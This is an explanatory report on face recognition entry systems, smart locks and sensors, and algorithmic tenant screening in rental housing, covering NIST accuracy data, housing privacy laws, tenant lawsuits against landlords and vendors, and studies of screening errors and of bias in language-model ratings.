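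If a building used this algorithm at this setting and had 100 residents who were Nigerian women over 65, a nonresident from the same group would have about a 75 percent chance of opening the door. A sensible owner would choose a higher threshold, but could not see the problem from the overall false match rate. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which causes some extra failed entries for everyone.

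These results do not translate directly into American racial categories, because NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. An owner can still look up a vendor's algorithm by name and version in NIST's tables and see how much its error rates vary. If the vendor won't say which algorithm it uses, the owner cannot check this.

When the system looks for banned people, a false match can get someone stopped for no reason, and this happens more often to members of groups with more false matches. An algorithm that is acceptable for opening a door may therefore be a bad choice for spotting banned visitors.

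### Why a doorway is harder than a laboratory

False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples that apply to an entrance. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or very short people at an angle. A resident who uses a wheelchair could have the same problem. Differences between groups in false non-matches are usually small in tests, but a badly placed camera can create a large one.

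Doorways also get glare from the street, and people wear hoods and scarves in winter and don't always stop for the camera. The face recognition companies that GAO interviewed named poor lighting, facial expressions, obscured features, and old or low-resolution stored photographs as causes of error. Better lighting at the door is cheap and would be useful even without face recognition.

Low resolution can also cause false matches. Grother shows that when the face in a picture is only 32 by 24 pixels, images of different people can get a high similarity score. The system should reject a tiny or blurred face instead of comparing it.

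An owner should test the system at the actual door, with volunteers, for several weeks that include dark evenings and bad weather. The volunteers should keep using their keys while the system records whether it would have let them in. With 3,000 attempts, an owner can tell a 1 percent failure rate from a 3 percent one. The owner should also check which volunteers the system repeatedly fails to recognize.

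That test provides almost no information about false matches, because they are too rare to show up. NIST suggests running large numbers of searches offline. If all 1,000 residents enrolled and agreed to the comparison, the vendor could compare each resident's photograph with everyone else's, a total of 499,500 pairs. At a false match rate of one in a million, there should be about one false match for every two such tests, not counting relatives. Ten false matches would mean the rate is much higher for these residents than the vendor claims.

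### What public housing agencies asked HUD

The ten agencies that GAO interviewed mainly used face recognition to let in tenants and their authorized guests. All wanted more direction from HUD. Six did not know what counted as a tenant's consent. They asked whether a sign at the entrance was enough, whether they needed written permission before adding a face to the database, and what to do if a tenant refused. Six wanted to know which uses HUD permits, including whether they could give data to the police. Five asked about managing the data, such as how long to keep images after a tenant moved out, and only one asked about accuracy.

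HUD had told the agencies in a September 2023 letter to balance security with residents' privacy, but the letter did not answer these questions. GAO recommended more specific written direction. HUD first said it had no plans to write any. It wanted to preserve the agencies' autonomy and said it would have to survey them to learn what they needed. GAO replied that the risks were already well documented and no survey was necessary.

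HUD has since changed its position and told GAO in December 2025 that it would issue written guidance on permitted uses, consent, data management and accuracy, with help from an outside adviser. HUD gave no date for the guidance, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. In the meantime, a housing agency that installs face recognition has to write its own rules.

In 2023 HUD barred agencies from spending its emergency safety and security grants on face recognition, but they could still buy it with other funds. The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, first introduced in 2019, would prohibit the technology in most housing that HUD funds, but it has not become law.

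### State and city laws

Most American tenants live in places with no law that specifically covers face recognition at their building. The strongest general law on biometric data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private landlord or association that collects face templates to explain in writing what it is collecting and why, get a written release from each person, and publish a schedule for destroying the data. The act does not cover government bodies, so public housing agencies are exempt.

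A person whose data a company collects unlawfully can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, without proving any other harm. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person count as one violation, but a landlord who negligently enrolled 1,000 residents without releases could still owe $1 million. Many of the lawsuits have concerned employers' fingerprint time clocks, and courts have had little chance to apply the act to apartment entrances.

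New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021 covers apartment buildings with electronic entry systems, including fobs and face recognition. It does not ban face recognition, but owners need each tenant's consent, must provide a privacy policy, and must destroy most entry data within 90 days. Tenants can sue if an owner unlawfully sells their data.

Portland, Oregon, prohibits private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops. The ban exempts private residences, so it probably does not cover a locked apartment lobby.

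New York State Assembly bill A6363, *An Act to amend the real property law* (2025), would go further by making it unlawful for a landlord to obtain, keep or use a face recognition system on residential premises, or any information from one. The bill makes no exception for tenants who agree to it. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10,000, and anyone scanned could sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever was greater. It is not clear whether a condo board would count as a landlord under the bill.

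A6363 has not passed. Spivack (2026) reports in *The real estate bills Albany passed, killed or kicked down the road* that any bill the state Senate had not approved when it adjourned in June 2026 could not pass until the next year. Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, still listed A6363 as active in November. But the legislature's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

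The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026), sponsored by Pierina Sanchez, would prohibit owners of apartment buildings from using biometric recognition to identify tenants or their guests. A similar earlier bill, *Int. No. 425*, had 17 council members as sponsors but did not become law. The Council's technology committee has postponed a vote on the new bill.

A separate bill to restrict face recognition in stores and arenas has moved faster. By August 2026 it had 28 sponsors on the 51-member Council and the support of the mayor's administration, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). Lane reports that a companion bill from Sanchez, apparently the residential one, had neither a majority nor the backing of the city's consumer commissioner. The bill for businesses had not passed by November 13, when the privacy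 group S.T.O.P. was still calling for it.

### Consent when refusing could cost a home

Illinois and New York City both rely on consent, which works well for a phone that unlocks with a face because the owner can use a passcode instead. But when refusing would mean moving out, a tenant's signature on a consent form shows only that they knew about the system, not that they would have chosen it.

The Illinois act expressly allows an employer to make the release a condition of employment, but it has no similar provision for housing. A tenant could argue that a landlord therefore cannot make the release a condition of the lease, and a landlord could answer that nothing in the act prohibits it.

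China has given residents a clearer right to an alternative. In 2021, its Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who refuse face recognition at their building's entrance and who ask the property manager for another reasonable way to prove who they are. National rules in force since June 2025 prohibit using face recognition as the only method of verification if another method would serve the same purpose.

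Offering residents another way in, such as a fob, weakens the security argument for face recognition, because a thief who steals a fob can get in too. The building is then no more secure than it would be with fobs alone, and face recognition mostly adds convenience. Requiring both a fob and a face scan would be more secure, but then every resident would have to enroll, whether or not they wanted to.

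Supporters of a ban can argue that consent rules are not enough, because owners will be tempted to make the alternative to face recognition slow or awkward. The main argument against a ban is that some residents want the technology. A door that opens by itself may help someone who has arthritis or is carrying a child and groceries. Requiring an equal alternative would let these residents keep face recognition, but somebody would have to check that the alternative stayed equal.

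Consent from residents also does not cover their guests. To search for a face, the software has to make a template of every face it scans, including those of visitors and delivery workers who never consented. An owner can reduce the number of these scans by having the system start only when someone presses a button. A system that looks for banned people cannot work that way, because it has to scan everyone.

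### Rules for an owner who goes ahead

The alternative key should open the same doors at the same hours, with no extra fee and no need to give a reason. It should be available from the first day, not only after the software has failed someone. The Fair Housing Act already requires reasonable accommodations for disability, so some residents would have a right to another way in regardless of the owner's policy. The building also needs a way to let people in at night when the network is down.

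It is safer not to keep a central database of faces. Some systems can store the template on the resident's phone or card and compare it there or at the door. A thief could copy a central database, and residents cannot change their faces the way they change a password. In June 2026 hackers broke into the systems of Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, and later published 45 gigabytes of data. According to Guerrero, the data included face recognition records and surveillance logs from up to 26 million visitors.

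The owner should set a separate time limit for each kind of data. Images of people the software did not recognize can usually be deleted within a day, unless there has been an incident. An entry log might be useful for a month. A resident's face template is no longer needed for entry once the resident moves out or switches to a fob, so the system should delete it that day. The contract should apply the same limits to the vendor, including its backups, and specify whether the vendor may train its software on residents' faces.

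Managers need to check that deletion works, because some systems store face templates in a search index, and NIST notes that removing one person from such an index may not be simple. A manager can test this by enrolling a staff member, deleting the record and having that person stand in front of the camera. If the door opens, the deletion failed, but copies could remain even if it stays shut, so the owner still needs the vendor to confirm in writing that none do.

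An owner should have a written rule on police access before the first request arrives. A careful owner would require a warrant or court order except in an emergency, hand over only the records the order covers, and tell the resident unless the law forbids it. The owner should send any demand from immigration authorities to a lawyer before handing anything over. Guerrero cites Associated Press reporting that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has sent landlords subpoenas for tenant information without legal justification. ICE can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge, but it generally has to go to court to enforce one.

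## Replacing keys with smart locks and sensors

Face recognition is usually used only at the building entrance. Smart locks are also installed on apartment doors, often with a thermostat and leak sensors, so their records include data from inside the home. The vendor SmartRent (2026) reports that it serves 15 of the top 20 apartment operators.

The most detailed public account of such a system comes from tenants who are suing SmartRent and the landlord Equity Residential. The ACLU of Northern California filed their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* in December 2025. The complaint relies on SmartRent's own documents and a technical analysis of one tenant's lock, but it gives only the tenants' side.

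### What the devices record

The tenants' locks open with a phone, a smartwatch or a code. According to the complaint, each time someone unlocks the door, the lock sends SmartRent the time and that person's full name. The records list guests with their own codes separately. The lock also sends a record when someone locks the door by hand.

The thermostat sends every change of setting, as well as the temperature and humidity, even when it is idle. The leak sensor detects water near sinks, heaters and appliances. It collects little about the resident, but the tenants say that staff inspect the apartment after every alert, true or false. A hub connects the devices to the internet. Equity's handbook told tenants to connect the hub to their own Wi-Fi or modem and not to unplug it.

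Video intercoms typically store the time of each call, the apartment called and a picture of the visitor.

SmartRent stores the data from its devices and advertises that landlords can view it. Under its privacy policy, the landlord's policy applies when SmartRent handles data on the landlord's behalf. Adrian Phua, a tenant, asked SmartRent for his data under California's consumer privacy law. The company sent his name, phone number, email and street addresses, and the IP address of his last sign-in. It sent no door records, although its app shows tenants the past 30 days of activity. A resident should therefore send such a request to the landlord as well as the vendor.

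### One resident's week of door records

Suppose a resident named Dana lives alone and has given a dog walker and a friend separate codes. The events in this table are illustrative.

| Lock events | What a manager might infer | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: locked at 8:10 a.m., Dana's code at 6:35 p.m. | The apartment was empty all day | A visitor was inside |
| Tuesday: walker's code at 12:30 p.m., locked at 12:50 | Dana has a dog | Somebody dropped off a package |
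| Wednesday: friend's code at 7:45 p.m., next event Thursday at 7:50 a.m. | The friend stayed overnight | The friend left at ten and nobody locked the door |
| Friday: locked at 5:40 p.m. Dana's code next appears Sunday at 9:15 p.m. | Dana was away for the weekend | Dana came home using the friend's code |
| Saturday: friend's code at 11 a.m. and 10 p.m. | Dana is subletting | The friend is feeding the dog |

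The lock records which code was entered, but not who entered it, so none of these inferences is certain. Data from other devices can make some of them more certain. For example, if the thermostat stayed at 60 degrees all weekend in winter, Dana was probably away.

Leases often limit how long guests can stay and prohibit subletting without permission, so a wrong inference can harm a tenant. Suppose an owner has 500 apartments, 10 of them illegally sublet, and searches for those where the tenant's code has gone unused for two weeks while another code is in use. If the search finds 8 of the 10 but also flags 5 percent of the other 490, whose tenants may be traveling or in the hospital, it will flag about 33 apartments, of which only about a quarter are illegally sublet. A manager should therefore ask the tenant for an explanation before doing anything else.

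Motion and sound sensors reveal tenants' activity at home more directly than smart locks do. The ACLU of New Hampshire and its partners brought a class action against a New Hampshire housing agency over monitors inside tenants' apartments. They allege that each monitor logs the sound level about once a minute, and that one apartment's monitor logged more than 140,000 motion events in seven months, or roughly one every two minutes. They also say the agency keeps the data indefinitely and lets employees view it on demand. Because the landlord is a government body, constitutional limits on searches apply.

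### The suit against Equity Residential and SmartRent

*San Francisco Tenants Union v. SmartRent* began in San Francisco Superior Court on December 4, 2025. The plaintiffs are the union and three current or former Equity tenants. Elana Diestel rents a San Francisco studio that already had the lock and hub when she moved in around May 2023. William Solis had lived in his San Francisco apartment for almost six years when Equity installed a digital lock, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Sues San Francisco Landlords over AI-Powered Surveillance in Tenants' Homes*. Phua lived in San Jose and received a lock, a thermostat and a leak sensor in 2024. Solis and Phua have since moved out.

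The tenants allege that Equity made the system a condition of living there. A lease addendum treated disobeying the landlord's smart-home policies as a default, which can lead to eviction. The tenants also allege that the records show when people sleep, travel and have guests.

The complaint is less specific about what Equity did with the records. The tenants believe, but have not yet shown, that Equity feeds SmartRent's data into its own management software. They point to SmartRent's advertising for an AI tool that lets landlords ask questions in ordinary language, such as which apartments use over 50 percent more heating and cooling than average. The advertising does not show whether Equity has asked such questions. The complaint does not describe a tenant whom Equity evicted or fined because of the data.

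The main claim rests on the California constitution. Voters added privacy to its inalienable rights in 1972, and the California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) that the right binds private parties. Under *Hill*, the tenants must show a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances and a serious invasion. The defendants can answer that they had good reasons, and the tenants can reply that less intrusive measures would have worked as well. The athletes in *Hill* lost their challenge to drug testing, partly because they had chosen to play college sports.

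It will therefore probably matter a great deal whether Equity's tenants had a comparable choice. The tenants' lawyers argue that nobody can sign away privacy at home as a condition of a lease, and that moving is not a realistic alternative in San Francisco. Equity's reasons may also justify some devices better than others. Preventing water damage is a good reason for a leak sensor, but not for a lock that reports who came home and when.

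The tenants also allege intrusion upon seclusion, nuisance and breach of the landlord's duty to let them live undisturbed. Diestel and the union also allege harassment under San Francisco's rent ordinance. The plaintiffs want the court to declare that the system violates tenants' privacy, order an end to data collection from their homes, and award damages and legal fees.

The companies asked the court to send the case to private arbitration instead of answering the complaint. In *Equity Defendants’ Motion to Compel Arbitration & Stay Proceedings* (2026), the landlord, Equity Residential, denies violating anyone's privacy and argues that tenants agreed to arbitrate when they ticked a box accepting SmartRent's terms. It says that 70 to 85 percent of residents in the buildings at issue registered for the app and that only four apartments opted out of the installation. In its own filing, SmartRent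 (2026) calls the app entirely optional because tenants could use a physical key, a door code and wall controls.

The tenants dispute that they had a free choice. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to SmartRent’s Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2026), their lawyers say that Equity created the accounts itself, that SmartRent's emails told tenants how to get into their homes, and that the lease threatened them with default. The leases also send legal disputes to a court in the building's county, and the union never accepted SmartRent's terms. The four opt-outs show that some people could refuse, but not that Equity told everyone they could.

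The court scheduled a hearing on arbitration for April 29, 2026. The ACLU of Northern California's web page on the case, *San Francisco Tenants Union, et al. v. Smart Rent, et al* (2025), still listed it as active in June. The arbitration motions are not about whether the system invades privacy. If the case goes to arbitration under SmartRent's terms, the rulings will be confidential, so other tenants may never learn how the arbitrator ruled on privacy.

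### The Latch dispute in New York

An earlier dispute in New York ended before any ruling on privacy. In 2018 the owners of a building on West 45th Street in Manhattan installed smart locks made by Latch on the lobby, mailroom and elevator. According to UrbanTurf, some other locks in the building also took mechanical keys, but the lobby lock did not. Five tenants sued that October.

CBS News reported that the owners told the court the system was for security, while the older tenants suspected it was an attempt to push them out. The tenants also objected that Latch's privacy policy allowed the company to collect location data and use it for marketing, according to Engadget's *Tenants win right to have physical keys in NY smart lock case* (2019).

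One plaintiff's 93-year-old husband did not use a cellphone and had trouble climbing three flights of stairs. Some headlines said the lock had trapped him. iDigHardware, a site about door hardware, pointed out that he could still leave by the stairs but had no phone to work the elevator. That distinction makes little difference to someone who can't manage the stairs.

In May 2019 the owners agreed to provide physical keys, and a judge approved the settlement, according to Gothamist's *Hell's Kitchen Landlord Sued For Keyless Entry System Agrees To Provide Keys*. Latch was then in more than 1,000 buildings in the city, but the settlement bound only the parties who signed it. The judge did not decide whether a landlord may require an app, so the case set no precedent, though tenants elsewhere can cite it in negotiations.

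The tenants' lawyer, Michael Kozek, told Gothamist that landlords had used such systems to "surveil, track, and intimidate tenants". This is an advocate's claim, not a court's finding, but some landlords have a motive. A rent-stabilized tenant in New York can lose the right to renew if the apartment is not their primary residence, and a door log with long gaps could help a landlord argue that it isn't. The gaps may instead be there because the tenant was away caring for a relative or used a mechanical key.

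### Why owners want them

An owner can cancel a lost phone's access or a former tenant's code without changing the lock. Office staff can unlock the door remotely for a plumber, and a leak sensor can detect a leaking water heater before it damages the apartment below. Equity also says its system lowers residents' utility bills and its buildings' carbon footprint. According to the complaint, Equity told investors in 2024 that smart-home technology was "revenue generating".

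Savings on keys alone may not pay for a smart lock system. Suppose a 200-unit building changes 70 locks a year at $80 each, or $5,600, and a smart system costs $7 per apartment per month, or $16,800 a year. Eliminating every lock change would cover only a third of the subscription. The rest would have to come from savings on staff time, energy and water damage, or from higher rents. These prices are illustrative.

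The owner can buy the devices separately. A leak sensor works without a smart lock, and some keypad locks store codes in the lock itself and have no internet connection.

### Choices to make before installation

Residents should know how to opt out before the installer arrives. The lease should state that residents can refuse the system without breaching it or paying extra. The owner should not create an account for anyone who refuses.

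A resident who uses a physical key may still appear in the log, because a connected lock can report that it has opened or closed however someone turns it. The California tenants allege that their locks report manual locking. An owner can check by turning the key and looking at the manager's screen. If the event appears there, a resident who wants no record needs an ordinary lock or one with its connection switched off.

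A landlord rarely needs a record of when residents enter and leave their own apartments. If the system cannot avoid making one, it should delete the record within days. It should keep records of entries by staff and contractors for longer and show them to the resident, who may need to prove that somebody came in.

The owner should decide which employees can open the log and require them to record a reason each time. The contract should prohibit the vendor from using identifiable records for anything except running the system. Residents can ask the manager to show them the screen for their own apartment, and they will often learn more from it than from a privacy policy.

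If one person in a household controls the smart lock account, they may be able to monitor when a partner comes and goes, so each adult needs separate access. Someone leaving an abusive partner also needs a quick way to cancel the partner's code.

Most smart locks on apartment doors run on batteries, so they keep working in a power cut. If the internet fails, a code stored in the lock usually still works, but remote unlocking usually does not. Entrance doors often depend on the building's power. When that power fails, some unlock and others stay locked from the outside, though people must always be able to get out.

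Before collecting the old keys, the owner should switch off the internet, then the power, and try every door with a phone, a code and a key. Residents also need a phone number that somebody will answer at any hour if a lock's battery dies.

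## Producing and reading a tenant screening report

A rental applicant can lose an apartment because a screening report includes a record that belongs to someone else. Almost two-thirds of the 400 California landlords surveyed for TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024) had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. The *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes the industry as hundreds of small companies and a few large ones.

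### From application to decision

An applicant typically provides a name, date of birth, Social Security number, past addresses and proof of income, and often pays a fee. Leasing staff enter the details on the screening company's website, and a report can come back almost instantly. The usual steps are:

1. The company checks the applicant's identity and may look for signs of fraud, such as an altered pay stub.
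2. It searches credit files, eviction records and criminal records. It often holds its own copies of the court records.
3. Matching software decides which records belong to the applicant.
4. A filter removes records that the landlord has chosen to ignore.
5. The software turns what remains into a list, a score or a recommendation.
6. The landlord's staff accept the applicant, reject them or set conditions, such as a larger deposit.

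Matching is difficult because court records rarely include a Social Security number. A criminal record often has a date of birth, but an eviction record may have only a name and the address of the apartment. The software also has to allow for misspellings, nicknames and changed surnames, so it may accept a partial match.

Some companies have matched records to applicants too loosely. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the CFPB linked complaints about reports containing other people's records to searches by name alone and to "wildcard" searches, which accept part of a name. In 2021 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion that matching by name alone violates the accuracy requirement in the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). It withdrew the opinion in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the requirement still applies.

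### CrimSAFE's settings

The best public description of a screening filter comes from a ten-day trial about CrimSAFE, a criminal history product that CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions sold to landlords. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut described the product's settings in detail, though the company may have changed them since.

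CrimSAFE searched a database of more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions. The landlord filled in a grid with 36 types of offense down the side and four levels of severity across the top: felony conviction, other felony charge, other conviction and other criminal charge. In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord entered a lookback period, the number of years for which such a record would count against an applicant. The maximum was 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. Similarly, the FCRA generally stops screening companies from reporting arrests more than seven years old but sets no limit for convictions.

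If a landlord enters five years for theft convictions below a felony, a four-year-old shoplifting conviction will produce a flag, but a six-year-old one will not. If the landlord enters zero, records of that kind are never flagged.

CoreLogic left these choices to landlords but influenced what they chose. When landlords asked for advice, its managers told them what other customers had chosen. In a training slide, the company warned that failing to fill in the grid would cause "high declines". After a quarterly review with one large customer, it suggested in a written summary that the customer might increase the lookback periods if the properties had trouble with crime.

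CoreLogic's unfiltered product, CrimCHECK, found criminal records for 14 percent of applicants, while the filtered product, CrimSAFE, reported them for 6 percent of the same pool. At WinnResidential, which manages more than 120,000 apartments, CrimSAFE found disqualifying records in 762 searches in 2018, or 2.2 percent of applicants.

By default, everyone who used CrimSAFE at a landlord's office could open the full records. Winn turned off this access for staff at its buildings because executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions. Those staff saw only the words "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, which they could not do without seeing the records.

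Carmen Arroyo encountered this system in April 2016, when she asked to have her son Mikhail move in with her. An accident had left him unable to walk, talk or care for himself. The building's manager ran the search, saw that it had found a record and told Arroyo that Winn had denied the application. Arroyo didn't learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge from before the accident. The Pennsylvania court told her in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn, and Winn accepted her son that June.

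In its answer to a state discrimination complaint, Winn said it did not know the facts behind the criminal record and trusted the results it received. But Winn's executives could have opened the full record at any time. CrimSAFE had matched the right person, so better matching would not have helped. Entering a zero in one box would have prevented the flag, and a manager who read the record might have prevented the denial. The Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) confirmed that the final decision on an applicant was Winn's.

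### Scores built by machine learning

A landlord who uses a filter can point to the criterion that caused a flag, but a machine-learning score has no single criterion to point to. The model might combine an applicant's debts, late payments, past addresses and eviction filings, using weights that nobody at the landlord's office has seen, and the landlord may choose only the cutoff score.

Reducing an applicant's record to a score makes errors harder to notice. A careful reader might question an eviction listed in a city where the applicant has never lived, but in a score the same mistake only lowers the number. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes in *Digital Denials* that some landlords receive only the score or recommendation.

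### How errors get into a report

The most damaging error is probably attaching someone else's record to an applicant, which is more likely when the applicant has a common name. The landlord's filter cannot correct this error, so it will treat a stranger's recent felony as the applicant's own.

A record can also be too old to report, or a court may have sealed it after the screening company copied it. The copy won't change unless the company checks the court's files again.

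One eviction case can appear several times in a report, for example when a company lists the filing and the judgment as separate events. An applicant with one case then looks like someone with a history of evictions. Other tenants do have several filings, because some landlords file repeatedly to collect late rent and let the tenant stay once it is paid.

A report can also make a dismissed eviction case look like one the tenant lost if it shows the filing but not the dismissal. Eviction records become public however the case ends, and screening companies may report them for seven years, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (2025). One sample report that the MIT researcher Wonyoung So examined gave a dollar amount without making clear whether the landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered it.

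Even a small error rate can make a large share of flags wrong. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 500 have a record. The matching software finds 475 of them, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,500, or 95 people. Of the 570 flags, about 17 percent attach someone else's record to the applicant. The table compares this with a looser and a stricter matching rule, also using illustrative figures.

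| Matching rule | Real records found | People wrongly flagged | Flags that concern someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, wrongly flags 3% | 490 | 285 | 37% |
| Example above, wrongly flags 1% | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| Stricter, wrongly flags 0.1% | 450 | about 10 | 2% |

The stricter rule misses 50 records instead of 25 but falsely flags about 85 fewer people. A screening company may still prefer the looser rule, because a landlord may complain after renting to someone whose record was missed but may never find out that they rejected someone over a false match. The CFPB said in a 2022 announcement that screening companies appear inclined to include negative information even when it might be wrong.

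The share of wrong flags also rises when fewer applicants have records. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants had a record, and the software still found 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong.

### How common the errors are

Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the whole industry. According to GAO, the CFPB received about 26,700 complaints related to tenant screening from January 2019 to September 2022, and about 17,200 of them (64 percent) concerned inaccurate information. The share of reports with errors can't be inferred from these complaints, because people with accurate reports have less reason to complain, while many applicants never see their report and can't know that it is wrong.

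Fixing an error in one report may not be enough. Some renters told the CFPB that the same mistake appeared again in later reports.

The best measurement of errors is of the court records that screening companies use. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) analyzed 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states. On average, 22 percent either were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history. Because the figure combines unclear records with false ones, it does not mean that 22 percent of tenants with a record were never evicted. A screening company that copies these records without checking them will repeat these problems in its reports.

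Federal agencies have sued several companies over accuracy. GAO describes three cases, all of which ended in settlements or agreed court orders:

- **AppFolio (2020).** The government alleged that the company used incorrect and obsolete eviction and arrest records, some more than seven years old, and relied on a supplier's data without verifying it enough. AppFolio agreed to pay a fine and improve its procedures.
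- **TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions (2023).** Federal regulators alleged that the company reported sealed and incorrect eviction records and did not tell consumers who asked where it had obtained its information. The settlement required better checks, payments to consumers and a civil penalty.
- **Five background screening companies (2023).** The Federal Trade Commission alleged that they reported criminal records that were nonexistent or irrelevant, such as traffic violations. It also said they let subscribers edit reports without adequate verification.

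These cases show that large companies as well as small ones have been accused of basic errors. They do not show how often the errors occurred, and a settlement does not prove that the allegations were true.

### How landlords use scores

Landlords can misread even an accurate report. *Which Information Matters* (So, 2022) tested this with 209 people who said they were landlords, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each judged 25 invented applicants, making 5,225 decisions in total. The reports hid the applicants' names and gave them all similar, fair credit scores.

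So's experiment randomly varied how much the landlords saw. One kind of report showed only that a record existed. Another gave full details, such as whether a judge had dismissed an eviction case. The third showed a low, medium or high risk score, with the details behind a link. The table gives the acceptance rates implied by So's results for applicants with an eviction record, counting landlords who asked for a larger deposit as accepting.

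| What the report showed | Filing, dismissal or settlement | Judgment against the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 74% | 73% |
| Full details, no score | 74% | 68% |
| Risk score, details behind a link | 65% | 42% |

When the report gave full details, landlords accepted tenants who had lost their cases almost as often as tenants whose cases had ended in dismissal or settlement. The six-point gap was not statistically significant. When the report displayed a score, the gap grew to 23 points. Among landlords whose written explanations So analyzed, nearly half said they rejected applicants with any eviction record. The landlords read criminal records more carefully, and 60 percent said they considered details such as the charge or its date.

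So calls the reliance on scores automation bias, a tendency to follow a computer's assessment even when better information is available. That reading is reasonable, but the scores in the experiment matched the seriousness of the records, so following them was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment did not test whether landlords would also follow a score based on an error. The details were also behind a link, which could explain part of the effect.

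The participants were also not typical of the landlords who buy the most software, since about 87 percent managed ten or fewer units. None of them had a real apartment at stake in their decisions.

Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed and observed 157 landlords in lower-cost housing markets in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, according to the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* (2021). More professional landlords tended to use screening algorithms, while smaller ones relied on "gut feelings" about an applicant's appearance, demeanor and family.

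In interviews described by Duke Law (2025), small landlords were more flexible when a tenant could explain a problem, while large companies tended to disregard explanations. Replacing software with personal judgment therefore lets applicants explain themselves, but it also makes the decision more open to the landlord's prejudices. A written standard that allows explanations would partly avoid both problems.

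### Language models as screeners and leasing agents

A landlord can now paste an application into a chatbot and ask for a rating. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 18 language models 32 versions of an application for a $1,500 apartment. In every version, the applicant had a steady job, a $60,000 income, good references and no recent missed rent or evictions. Only the applicant's stated race, sex, age, citizenship and education differed. Each model rated each version ten times.

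The average rating was 88.5 out of 100. Black applicants scored 1.6 points higher than white applicants with the same finances, women 0.7 points higher than men, and people with degrees 1.2 points higher than people without. White men without degrees averaged 86.6, and Black women with degrees averaged 90.2. These differences are small, but a landlord who required a score of 88 would tend to reject the white men without degrees and accept the Black women with degrees.

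Abdullah and Orji (2026) found bias in the opposite direction. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, they gave ten models 260 statements written in four varieties of English and measured how strongly the models associated each version with positive and negative words about a tenant. All ten linked African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did Standard American English. The test did not ask the models to accept or reject anyone, and a language model wrote the Nigerian versions.

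Together, the two studies suggest that a model might rate an applicant higher when the person is identified as Black but still penalize the way some Black applicants write. A landlord who tests a chatbot only by changing the stated race would miss that penalty.

Small differences between groups are also easy to misread. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiring, lending and medical decisions, showed that even if a model treats everyone alike, the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups will be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs, because six random numbers usually spread out more than two. A landlord should compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs of the same application.

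Language models can also influence which apartments people see before they apply. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-4, an older model, 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes. The study found racial steering, with the model directing people toward different neighborhoods by race. A later study of seven models in four cities found that steering varied substantially between cities, so a vendor's test in Chicago would be of little use in predicting how a model behaves in Atlanta.

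Simpler software can also stop people before they apply. Fair housing groups complained to HUD in 2024 that an automated tool from the company Tenant Turner prevented voucher holders from scheduling viewings. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) listed the complaint as pending. People stopped at this stage would not appear in a landlord's figures on rejected applications.

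### Do scores predict missed rent?

Landlords have good reason to screen tenants, because one who stops paying can cost them months of rent and legal fees, and they may recover little of it. Industry groups and screening companies told GAO that payment and credit histories can help identify tenants who are less likely to miss rent. They also said that screening catches false names, false Social Security numbers and fabricated pay stubs. Checking whether a pay stub is genuine doesn't require predicting what a tenant will do, so this benefit doesn't depend on how well scores predict behavior.

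Another benefit is consistency, since software that applies the same rule to everyone can prevent a leasing agent from excusing a bad record for one applicant but not another. If the rule is bad, however, the software will still apply it to every applicant.

There is much less evidence that scores predict missed rent. The CFPB described the information in screening reports as largely unvalidated, with uncertain predictive value. By industry estimates, only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of renters have a rental payment history in the consumer reporting system. For nearly all other renters, a score has to rely on other information, such as how they repaid loans and credit cards. But someone short of money may pay the rent first and put off a credit card bill.

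The advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology argues in *Comments to FTC and CFPB on Tenant Screening* (2023) that some common screening criteria are not reliable predictors, and NCLC (2023) argues the same about criminal records. Within the industry, Peter Lohmann, who writes a newsletter for property managers, argues in *Issue #161* that managers are confident about how to choose tenants but that none of them know what works.

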